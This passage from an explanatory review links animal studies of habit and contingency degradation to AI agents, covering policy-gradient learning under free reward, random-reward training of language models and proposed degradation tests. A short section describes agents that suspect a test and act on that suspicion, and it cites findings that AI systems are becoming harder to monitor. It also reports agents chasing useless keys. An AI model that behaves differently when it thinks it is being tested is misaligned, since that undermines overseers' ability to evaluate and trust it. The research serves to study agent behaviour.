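An experimenter could train animals for a long time on one response under an interval schedule, then give some of them a devaluation test to confirm that the response had become a habit. The experimenter could then put half of the remaining animals on extinction and half on true degradation.

Perez and Dickinson's equations imply that the habit should fade in extinction and survive in degradation, where presses still earn rewards. In the theories of Miller and colleagues and of Moskovitz and colleagues, reward does not directly strengthen the habit, so any difference between extinction and degradation must come from the goal-directed process. If the degradation group kept pressing despite being full and spending time eating, that would be good evidence that reward maintains habits, and would fill the gap left by rodent studies that used only omission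 or devaluation.

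## What response-independent reward does to an AI agent that is still learning

All four theories use two processes to explain persistence, but an AI agent can persist with only one. If training continues while reward arrives regardless of what the agent does, many learning rules leave its behavior roughly unchanged. The persistence then results from the learning rule, so it isn't evidence of a separate habit system.

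### Why free reward does not push an action down

Policy-gradient methods adjust an agent's policy directly. After each action, they change the policy's parameters to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, derives the rule step by step. For a single choice, the average update is

η × E[*R* × ∇ log π(*a*)]

where η is the learning rate, *R* is the reward, π(*a*) is the probability of the chosen action, and E means the average over actions and rewards. The term ∇ log π(*a*) is the change in the parameters that most increases the log-probability of that action.

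If the reward does not depend on the action, the average of this product equals the product of the two averages, E[*R*] × E[∇ log π(*a*)]. The second average is always zero:

E[∇ log π(*a*)] = Σ π(*a*) × ∇π(*a*)/π(*a*) = ∇ Σ π(*a*) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Free rewards that follow a press make pressing more likely, and those that follow a pause make waiting more likely, but on average the two effects cancel.

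Suppose an agent can either press or wait, and its only parameter is the log-odds of pressing, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of a press. A reward *R* after a press raises the log-odds by η*R*(1 − *p*), and the same reward after a wait lowers them by η*Rp*. The average change per step is therefore

η*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for pressing − average reward for waiting)

If an outcome is worth 1 and pressing costs nothing, the difference in brackets is ΔP. The agent's policy follows the contingency although the agent never calculates it. When ΔP falls to zero, so does the average update, and learning does not systematically reduce pressing.

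### Adding a small cost

If each press reduces the agent's reward by a small amount *c*, the average change in the log-odds under degradation is −η*cp*(1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to the four cases used for rats, with η = 0.1 and *c* = 0.01.

| Case | Reward for pressing minus reward for waiting | Average change per step at *p* = 0.6 | Average change per step at *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
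| Training | 0.04 | +0.00096 | +0.00004 |
| Degradation | −0.01 | −0.00024 | −0.00001 |
| Omission | −0.06 | −0.00144 | −0.00006 |
| Extinction | −0.01 | −0.00024 | −0.00001 |

Under degradation, the agent that presses 99% of the time changes about 24 times more slowly than the one that presses 60% of the time, because it seldom waits and each of its many presses barely moves the parameter. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general rule for policies with a separate parameter for each action. The gradient is proportional to the action's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. With two such parameters, the log-odds would change twice as fast, but the ratio between the two agents would be the same.

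The slowdown produces something like the overtraining effect. The next table assumes that the agent starts at even odds and follows the average update exactly.

| Probability of pressing after training | Training steps needed to reach it | Steps of degradation needed to return to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 410 | 1,600 |
| 0.9 | 3,300 | 13,300 |
| 0.99 | 27,000 | 108,000 |

Unlearning takes four times as long as learning in every row, because the difference in reward is 0.04 in training and 0.01 under degradation. The longer the agent trains, the longer it persists, even though it has no second system and no default policy like the one Moskovitz and colleagues built into theirs.

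The average update is also the same in extinction as in degradation, so comparing the two conditions could help distinguish slow policy-gradient learning from the kind of habit Perez and Dickinson describe, which should fade only in extinction.

A single agent may not follow the average closely. If free rewards arrive with probability 0.05 per step, the random part of each update at *p* = 0.6 is typically about 0.011, or 45 times the average change. The random parts partly cancel while the average changes add up, so the two become comparable after about 2,000 steps. Until then, one agent might press more and an identical one less, so an experimenter would need to train many copies. Subtracting the average reward before each update reduces this noise, and Stanford's *Policy Gradients* notes that subtracting such a baseline does not change the average update.

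### Agents that learn action values

An agent that learns action values, as in model-free Q-learning, responds differently. After training at the same rates, it estimates the value of pressing at 0.04 and of waiting at 0. Free reward raises the true value of waiting to 0.05. Once the agent's estimate for waiting passes 0.04, it switches to waiting, even if it had pressed almost every time until then.

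An agent can learn how much reward follows waiting only by waiting. With a learning rate of 0.01, its estimate for waiting passes 0.04 after about 160 waits on average. An agent that waits in 40% of steps reaches that point in about 400 steps, one that waits in 1% of steps needs about 16,000, and one that never waits will keep pressing indefinitely.

This agent keeps pressing because its estimate for waiting is out of date. Its estimate for pressing is still correct, since a press earns what it did before. Longer training can also produce this persistence if the designers make the agent explore less as training goes on.

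### Exploration and entropy bonuses

Designers often make a value-learning agent choose at random in a small share of steps, which guarantees that it sometimes waits. For policy-gradient agents, a common method is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being less predictable. In the two-action example, a bonus with weight τ changes the average update to

η*p*(1 − *p*) × (difference in reward − τ × log-odds)

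With the bonus set at τ = 0.01, the log-odds of pressing settle at 4 during training instead of continuing to rise, and the agent presses 98% of the time. Under degradation, the log-odds fall toward −1, where the agent would press 27% of the time, and they pass even odds after about 18,000 steps. Without the bonus, an agent starting from the same 98% would need about 63,000 steps to reach even odds.

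Simulations in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) show a similar contrast. A policy that started out choosing a poor action almost every time took about 8 million updates to move away from it, but far fewer with an entropy bonus. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that in the worst cases the delay can grow exponentially or faster with the size of the problem.

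The entropy bonus also makes a decline in pressing harder to interpret. Even if pressing carries no penalty, an agent with the bonus will drift from pressing 98% of the time to 50% once reward no longer depends on pressing, because reward no longer counteracts the bonus. The agent gains only the bonus by pressing less. Neither persistence nor decline during training reliably shows how an agent chooses its actions unless the experimenter knows the learning rule and its settings.

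### Language models trained with random rewards

Researchers have trained large language models on rewards that did not depend on the models' answers. The models sometimes changed a great deal, which is unexpected given the cancellation described above.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them, and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Normally a response scores 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the random condition, each response had a 0.5 chance of scoring 1, whatever it contained.

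The model initially solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. Random rewards raised this by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Other probabilities of reward, from 0.001 to 0.7, also improved performance. A probability of zero changed nothing, since every response then received the same reward.

Shao and colleagues also found that, after training with random rewards, the model more often reasoned by writing Python code, which it had no way to run. The share of responses with code rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. Before training, 60.9% of responses with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without it. If those rates had stayed the same, the extra code would have raised accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. The model also reached 64.4% accuracy without any training when the researchers made it begin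 each response with "Let's solve this using Python."

Correct rewards also increased the use of code at first, but code use later declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that on logic puzzles, correct rewards made another Qwen model write less code, while random rewards had no significant effect. Random reward gives a model no information it could use to replace an old method with a better one.

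### Whether the clipping rule explains the change

Shao and colleagues recognized that random rewards should not push a model in any direction on average, and proposed that GRPO's clipping rule creates such a push. GRPO can make several updates from the same batch of responses. To limit these updates, the clipping rule stops pushing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) up or down once it has moved in that direction by more than a set proportion, usually 20%.

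*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can favor what a model already tends to do. For a token with a probability of 0.5, upward pushes stop at 0.6 and downward pushes at 0.4. For a token at 0.85, downward pushes stop at 0.68, but the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but for the likelier token only the downward pushes are cut off, so on balance its probability rises.

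When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably increased accuracy or the use of code. Some runs without clipping still improved by chance. In 2025 Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open, but in the abstract of a February 2026 revision they attributed the effect of random rewards to clipping.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the idea on a problem much closer to contingency degradation, a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. Training with GRPO favored whichever action had been more likely at the start, while a plain policy-gradient method did not. Free reward could therefore make an agent trained with GRPO more likely to choose a useless action. When rewards on mathematics problems were random, methods that follow the true gradient left performance flat, but GRPO improved the model in one run and made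 it worse in another.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping caused the language-model gains. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is less convincing than the experiments because the unclipped part averages out under random rewards, so a much smaller correction can matter more if it is consistently in the same direction, as the small cost was in the two-action example.

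Chen and colleagues found that clipping made a policy more certain under random rewards, while the same model became less certain without it. But they attribute the gains to the model's strength rather than to clipping, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong responses for random rewards to reinforce. This explains why training disrupts strong models less, but not why they improve, since in the paper's equations the correct responses in a group still receive an average push of zero.

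Clipping can make an agent that receives free reward prefer familiar actions, but it is still uncertain how much clipping contributed to the gain on MATH-500. Results vary so much between runs that a few successful ones do not establish a cause.

### Whether the benchmark was contaminated

The gain may also have been easier to produce because the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B, a comparable model from another family, did so in 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems word for word from a newer set. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model but random rewards gave no reliable gain.

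They also found that the model's initial score was low partly because of the chat format used in testing, so some of the improvement came from the model adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also compared the starting scores in papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores. A low starting score makes any later gain look larger.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that as training with incorrect rewards went on, the model assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems and lower probability to the full text. They traced the retrieval of memorized answers to particular middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling the activity of certain neurons there. This is good evidence that memorization contributed to the Qwen result.

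It can't explain every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested published snapshots of the language model OLMo-2, taken at different stages of its training, on newly generated arithmetic problems. One snapshot began at 13.5% accuracy, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 percentage points across eight runs. Most of that gain came from four runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

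The gain of 26.8 points came from the best of 12 snapshots from the later stage of training. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain, and it exceeded 10 points for only three snapshots. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two neighboring snapshots on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the later snapshot gained more. The effect therefore depends on what a model can already do, as well as on the learning rule and chance.

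### How far this resembles contingency degradation

The rewards in these studies were random from the start of that phase of training, unlike those in a degradation experiment. Shao and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to use code earlier, from worked solutions in the text it learned to predict. If so, there was never a reward that first depended on writing code and then stopped depending on it, so a rise in the use of code can't show insensitivity to such a change.

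Writing code was also useful to the model because it went with more correct answers, even though it made no difference to the reward. A rat that gets free pellets has no comparable second reason to press. The studies are still relevant to degradation because, within the random phase, responses with and without code were equally likely to earn a reward. They show what a learning rule can do to an established behavior when ΔP is zero.

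A closer test would be easy to set up. In another version of their experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded a response only if it contained the word "python", and within 20 steps more than 99% of the Qwen model's responses contained code. An experimenter could reward responses containing "python" with probability 0.5 and never reward others, for either a short or a long time, and then reward every response with probability 0.5.

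If the model kept writing code, the experimenter would need to know whether training had maintained the behavior. They could run the second phase many times with GRPO and many times with a method that follows the true gradient. Comparing the two sets of runs would show how much of the persistence came from GRPO. They could also freeze some copies of the model before the reward changed, which would remove the effect of further training.

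## Testing whether a trained AI agent acts from habit

Freezing a copy of a trained agent, so that its weights no longer change, rules out further training as the cause of its persistence in an action, but also removes the usual way for it to learn that the action no longer matters. A frozen agent can adapt only through its context (the text or images it currently receives) or a memory it can read. A degradation test of a frozen agent is therefore informative only if the agent can find out about the change and act on it.

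### What the agent needs in order to adapt

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action for each input. After training has stopped, if adding free rewards doesn't change the agent's input, it doesn't change these probabilities either. The agent then keeps acting as before, whether the action was habitual or goal-directed. Many game-playing agents would behave this way because their only input is the current screen, and the reward goes only to the training procedure.

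A language-model agent has more evidence to use, because its context usually includes its earlier actions and their results. The experimenter can let free outcomes appear there or tell the agent about them. But an agent that acts at nearly every step sees little of what happens when it doesn't act. Suppose a tool returns a record half the time, and the agent has to work out whether records also arrive half the time without a call, or only a quarter of the time. It needs about 21 steps without a call to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right answer. If it calls the tool in 95% of steps, it will take about 420 steps in total to get those 21. Switching the tool off occasionally would give it the evidence much sooner.

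The experimenter also has to check that the agent can change its behavior based on its context. One way is to degrade the contingency for an action the agent has barely practiced, as Molinero and colleagues did with the extra shape they showed their students. If the agent persists with that action too, it may be unable to adapt at all, and its persistence with a well-practiced action would then not be evidence of habit. Each action should also carry a small penalty, so that the agent has a reason to stop.

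Some tests of AI agents treat persistence as a sign of goal-directedness rather than habit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a model as showing goal-directedness if it rebuilds a fallen tower of blocks, or keeps measuring a height although each new measurement adds less. It also notes a drawback of counting repeated measurements, which is that language models can get stuck repeating the same output. The count can't distinguish this from deliberate effort.

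### Five reasons for carrying on

Suppose an agent has learned to call a tool to get records that earn it points. The records now arrive just as often without a call, and each call carries a small penalty, but the agent keeps calling.

The agent may call the tool out of habit, triggered by the familiar situation. The call is then a habitual means, an action the agent learned because it served an end and now performs regardless of whether it still does. An agent with this habit should keep calling the tool even when it can correctly answer that the tool makes no difference, and even when the records have lost their value.

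The agent may instead value the calls themselves, because training that rewards a result can leave an agent pursuing whatever usually came before it. Devaluing the records wouldn't stop this agent either, so devaluation can't distinguish this case from habit. A better test is to block the usual route, for example by putting the tool behind a menu that the agent has never used. An agent that values the calls should work out how to use the menu, while an agent acting from habit would have no learned response to it. However, a habit could carry over if the menu resembled the usual route.

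An agent that keeps making calls may not have noticed the change. To check, the experimenter can ask it how likely a record is with a call and without one, and can tell another copy of the agent about the change. If that copy stops calling, the original probably continued because it didn't know about the change.

An agent that has noticed the change may still have good reason to keep calling, because the change may not last. If a record earns one point, and each call deducts 0.05 points and produces a record half the time, then calling is worthwhile whenever the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the free records have stopped. Some patients with OCD gave a similar reason for continuing to press a useless key. To test for this reasoning, the experimenter can guarantee to one copy of the agent that the free records will continue, and increase the deduction per call for another.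 An agent that keeps calling because it doubts the free records will last should call less in both cases.

Finally, the agent may suspect that it is in a test and do what it thinks the experimenter wants. It might stop calling the tool because that is the textbook answer, or keep calling it because the instructions mention it. To check for this, the experimenter can present the same task once as ordinary work and once as an obvious experiment. A difference in behavior would suggest that the agent is responding to the test.

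| Reason for persisting | What the agent reports | If told that the change is permanent | If the records lose their value | If the usual route is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | The call makes no difference | Keeps calling | Keeps calling | Stops |
| Valuing the calls | The call makes no difference | Keeps calling | Keeps calling | Finds another route |
| Not noticing the change | The call is still needed | Stops | Stops | Finds another route for the records |
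| Doubt that the change will last | The call may be needed again | Stops | Stops | Finds another route if it is cheap |
| Recognizing a test | Whatever it thinks is expected | Depends on what it thinks is expected | Depends on what it thinks is expected | Depends on what it thinks is expected |

An agent may have more than one of these reasons at once, and a single measurement will rarely settle the matter.

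### Keys that were no longer useful

The best-known case of an AI agent pursuing a means to reward beyond the point where it is useful comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn reward. In training, each maze had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. They then tested the agents on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

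Langosco and colleagues describe the agents as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. That description suggests the agents valued keys for themselves, but a habit triggered by the sight of a key could also explain the result. The agents may also have failed to detect the change. The screen showed that keys outnumbered chests, but nothing in training had taught the agents what a surplus of keys meant, and their networks kept no memory from one screen to the next. It is much less likely that the agents doubted the change would last or recognized that they were being tested, because each was a small network that had learned only this game.

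The experiment was also not contingency degradation, because every chest still required a key and only the extra keys were useless.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game and defines valuing keys as having a second goal that rewards keys as well as chests. An agent with this goal has a reason to make long detours for keys it can never use. The two goals lead to much the same behavior in mazes with three keys and ten chests, but to different behavior in mazes with ten keys and three chests. This separates wanting keys from wanting chests, but a habit of collecting keys could produce the same detours. A locked room that the agent could enter only by an unfamiliar action would be a better test of whether it wanted the keys inside.

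The agents of Langosco and colleagues had a separate part, the critic, that estimated future reward during training. The critic only guides training and plays no part in choosing an action, so its estimates don't reveal what the agent is after. In another of their games, a coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The critic gave the highest value to the spot beside the wall, whether or not the coin was there. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the agents that reached it walked through it all 114 times. Leaving the spot the critic valued most looks like a habit, but the critic's estimates can't show whether it was one.

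Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, varied experience similarly helps animals stay goal-directed.

#### A language model with a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a comparable problem to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model moved through a grid shown to it in full as text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key.

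In other grids, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of these runs. This could be a sensible precaution, since picking up a key on a shortest route doesn't make the route longer. The key was still a distraction, because the model reached the goal slightly less often with the key than without it (71.4% against 75.5%).

A lack of information probably doesn't explain these results, because the grid showed that there was no door and the instructions explained what keys and doors did. But Arghal and colleagues had not trained the model to fetch keys, so any habit must have come from its earlier training, perhaps from the many games and stories in which keys are useful. Nobody can say how much practice that amounts to, so the experiment can't show whether more practice makes the behavior more rigid.

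### Whether the agent knows that the action is useless

Older language models were poor at judging contingencies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients each. In every list, patients were as likely to recover without the treatment as with it. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

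| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues included no lists in which the treatment worked, so the models might have given those even higher ratings. They also acknowledge that the models may avoid the ends of a scale. Asking for the two probabilities separately avoids that problem, as it would with patients. All three models are far behind current ones, and nobody prompted them to reason step by step. Still, an experimenter shouldn't assume that an agent has understood a zero contingency just because the evidence is in its context.

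A model can also describe a situation correctly and act against its own description. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key, a door and a goal. In three selected examples, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. These examples show that such a gap can occur, but not how often.

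Okcu and colleagues also compared the action the model chose after reasoning with the action it chose when they forced it to answer at once. They estimated how much value each action lost relative to the best one, given what the model's internal activity implied about its position. The average loss over 3,194 decisions fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it. The estimate is rough because it relies on a model of the agent's preferences that predicted only 29.2% of new choices before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions.

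Forcing an agent to answer without reasoning is similar to the short deadlines that bring out old responses in people, and a degradation test could use it. If an agent called a useless tool when it had to answer at once but not after reasoning, it might have a habit that its reasoning normally corrects. A test that always allowed time to reason would miss such a habit.

### Tools that silently stop working

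*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) is the published experiment closest to a contingency test of a tool-using agent. It adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Four language models handled scheduling tasks over 90 turns, with three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure message. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then copied each session and continued it in three ways. Group B kept working in one copy, group A worked again in another, and group C worked for the first time in the third.

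The table shows the share of turns in which the model called no working tool. The last two columns are averages over all periods in which only group C worked. They compare the usual prompt with a prompt containing instructions to reuse the last tool that succeeded and to switch groups after a failure.

| Model | B continues | Back to A | New group C | All C periods, usual prompt | All C periods, told to switch |
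|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% | 18% | 0% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 6% | 25% | 34% | 36% | 0% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% | 34% | 44% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 19% | 17% | 57% | 61% | 52% |

With the usual prompt, gpt-5.5 rarely missed the working group, but when group C first began to work, only about a quarter of the model's calls went to C because it was calling several groups at once. Ye suggests that this reflects lingering uncertainty, and it is a sensible precaution if extra calls have little downside. The instruction to switch eliminated the misses in gpt-5.5 and deepseek-v4-pro, so both models could adapt within their context but had not been doing so fully. This is more consistent with doubt about which tools would keep working than with a rigid habit.

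The other two models did little better with the instruction, and mimo-v2.5 missed the working group more often. It did well when group A started working again, but it may never have given up group A. It sent only 40% of its calls to group B while B continued to work, but 82% to group A once A worked again. Its persistence looks more like habit, although it might also come from a limited ability to follow the instruction.

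Ye's test is a reversal and includes no free outcomes. The old tools stop working altogether and another group of tools starts to work, so an agent that keeps calling the old ones gets nothing. The working tools changed at the same points in every session, so the test can't show whether longer practice makes a model more persistent. The models also acquired their preferences within the session, and a new conversation would remove them. To compare an agent with an overtrained rat, an experimenter would need to train the action into the model's weights and then test it in a new conversation.

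### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may be less likely to suspect a test when it is fetching records than when someone is checking whether it behaves safely. But in a degradation test, results that used to require a call begin to arrive without one, and this strange change might well make the agent suspect a test.

Ye searched the reasoning of two models for signs that they recognized the experiment. Explicit references to a test, benchmark or experiment appeared in none of 35,095 pieces of reasoning from deepseek-v4-pro and in 37 of 44,240 from mimo-v2.5. This is some reassurance about those models, although a model may recognize a test without writing that it does. It is weaker evidence for newer models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that its pre-release tests suggest several of the properties that make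 AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### A devaluation design for machines

A language model could also imitate a habit even if it does not detect that it is being tested, because it has learned from text that describes habits and the experiments on them. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) address this problem in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* They ask when an experiment on an AI agent can provide evidence about a human psychiatric process, using compulsive behavior as a worked case.

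In this design, the experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, rewarding both for their responses to cues. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by telling the agents that the outcome is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change. The agents receive no feedback in the test that follows. If an agent's weights are frozen, the unannounced version would work only if the new rewards appeared in its context.

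Schulz and Scheuber compare two explanations of why an agent might keep responding for the worthless outcome. The first is that its goal-directed control is weak because it has a poor record of which response earns which outcome. The second is that long repetition has made the link from cue to response strong enough to override the agent's goals.

| Test | Prediction if goal-directed control is weak | Prediction if habit is excessive |
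|---|---|---|
| Brief or long training | The agent persists about equally after either | The agent persists only after long training |
| Questions about which response earns which outcome | The agent's knowledge is poor | The agent's knowledge is intact |
| Silencing the pathway from cue to response | The agent still persists | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

One proposed check for imitation is a "told copy", a copy of the untrained model that reads a written description of the training history but isn't trained. If the copy persists as the trained agent does, reading about the training is enough to produce the result, and the experiment can't show that training built a habit. If the copy doesn't persist, and the experimenter has already shown that it can use such a description in another task, then training did something that the description did not. None of the 43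 studies that Schulz and Scheuber reviewed used a told copy of a language model.

They also suggest asking models from other developers to predict the results in advance. Those models may well predict the pattern for excessive habit, because texts about habit describe it, and a match with that pattern would then be weak evidence of habit. Schulz and Scheuber therefore rely most on silencing, which changes the agent's internals but not its input. Imitation of text would not explain a change in the agent's behavior when its input is the same.

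Researchers can silence an agent's habit system only if it has a separate one, and Schulz and Scheuber note that current architectures rarely have separate goal-directed and habit components. Some researchers do build agents this way. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), each agent has a habit controller with 30 stored habits, each made up of a cue, an action and a strength. An experimenter could switch this controller off, as Moskovitz and colleagues removed the default policy from their agent. But because the designers built the habit system in, this test wouldn't show whether ordinary training produces one. In an ordinary language model, researchers would first have to find a pathway that carries the practiced response and little else.

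Nobody has run this design yet. It tests only devaluation, so it would not show how an agent responds when the outcome keeps its value but starts to arrive even when the agent doesn't act.

### Copies that did and did not control their rewards

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports an experiment on contingency that uses a design from research on learned helplessness. In the original experiments, one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while a second dog received the same shocks but could not control them. Schulz replaced the dogs with two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

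The model first learned to answer "B, then A" in a simple game. One copy then received a reward with probability 0.9 for this answer and 0.1 for any other. A second copy received the same rewards as the first copy, whatever it answered. Either copy lost 0.2 when it chose B first. The second copy thus went through contingency degradation while it was still learning, because it received a reward about nine times in ten whether or not it gave the practiced answer.

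Across eight pairs, the copies with control gave the practiced answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the copies without control gave it in only 634. The copies without control dropped a useless action that carried a small penalty, as the equations for policy-gradient learning predict. Schulz did not vary how long the model had practiced the answer, so the result doesn't show whether more practice would have slowed the decline.

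In this first experiment, the copies with control later learned a new task faster, but they had also practiced different answers from the copies without control. Schulz removed that difference in a second experiment with 16 pairs by training both copies in each pair on the same prewritten answers in the same order. Each batch had eight plays and two rewards, and the answer was "B, then A" in two of the plays. For one copy, the rewards always followed "B, then A", so ΔP was 1. For the other, they fell on plays chosen without regard to the answer, so ΔP was 0.

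Both copies in each pair then learned a new task with new symbols and three answers in a row. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards had followed its answers learned faster. Over the first eight updates, these copies' probability of a correct answer rose by an average of 8.67 percentage points more than that of the other copies. Schulz leaves open whether they learned faster because their answers had controlled the rewards or only because their earlier updates had been more consistent. When rewards always follow the same answer, every update pushes the model in the same direction, whereas rewards placed at random push it in different directions.

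The second experiment measured how fast the copies learned something new, so it is not a test of habit. But it gives a reason to freeze agents before testing them. Agents with different training histories may learn at different speeds. If training continued during a degradation test, an experimenter could mistake slow learning for habit.

### A proposed degradation test

No one appears to have published a full degradation test on AI agents. In such a test, the action still produces its outcome, the outcome also arrives without the action, and the amount of training varies. The test proposed below uses illustrative numbers throughout.

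1. A language-model agent learns to collect price records with one tool and weather records with another, in separate sessions. At each of 100 steps, it can call the available tool or wait. A call produces a record with probability 0.5 and costs 0.05 points, and each record earns one point. Nothing arrives without a call. The tool is off for another 25 steps, spread through the session.
2. The experimenter saves an early checkpoint, when the agent first uses both tools reliably, and a late one after ten times as many rewarded calls. Both are then frozen. The whole training is repeated from several independent starts, because copies of one trained agent are not separate subjects.
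3. Each frozen agent has several more sessions with each tool, all of which stay in its context. Price records now also arrive free. For half of the agents, the free records are weather records instead.
4. The agent then has both tools for a short session and chooses one of them, or neither, at each step. It learns that the same rules apply but that all the records will arrive at the end, so it gets no feedback while it is choosing.

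The agent receives free price records at the same rate it used to earn them. The table gives the expected points for the 100 steps in which a tool is available.

| Phase | Tool available | Agent calls at every step | Agent never calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Price | 45 | 0 |
| Training | Weather | 45 | 0 |
| Free price records | Price | 45 | 50 |
| Free price records | Weather | 95 | 50 |

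With the price tool, a record now arrives half the time whether or not the agent calls, so each call only loses points. With the weather tool, a free price record arrives at each step with probability 0.5, and a call still adds the same chance of a weather record. Calling the weather tool at every step is therefore worth 45 points more than waiting, as it was in training. This avoids a weakness of the rat procedure described earlier, in which free pellets also reduced the benefit of pressing the intact lever.

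Before the choice session, the experimenter copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the agent how likely each kind of record is with and without a call. The agent in the original conversation never sees the question, so the question can't affect its behavior the way it might affect a person's.

Other copies of both checkpoints take a devaluation test without receiving free records. They learn that price records no longer earn points, then choose between the two tools without feedback. Another group has the usual sessions with no free records, to show how often each checkpoint would choose the price tool if nothing had changed. A further group is told explicitly that price records will keep arriving without calls.

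#### How to read the results

An agent that calls tools to get the records should favor the weather tool at both checkpoints. The late checkpoint would show evidence of habit if it kept calling the price tool after both degradation and devaluation, even though it estimated the probabilities correctly and the early checkpoint had stopped. The experimenter would then put the price tool behind an unfamiliar menu to test whether the agent values the calls themselves.

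If the late checkpoint instead passes the devaluation test but fails the degradation test, long training may only have strengthened its belief that records require a call, as Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues suggested for overtrained rats. The agent's estimates and the results from the group told about the free records would show whether this was so.

A late checkpoint might also have become worse at using its context in general. To check, the experimenter could give both checkpoints an unrelated task in which a new tool becomes useless. Half of the agents in every group should get the task worded as routine office work, with no mention of points or trials, to see whether suspecting a test changes their behavior.

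Like many of the rat experiments, the design uses two actions and a ratio schedule, which tend to keep rats goal-directed. If the same holds for AI agents, both checkpoints could pass even though ordinary training on a single tool does produce habits. The experimenter should therefore also train some agents with only the price tool and an interval schedule. Some of these agents would later receive free price records and others free weather records. A call would still have to produce a price record as often as it did in training, so that the test does not become extinction.
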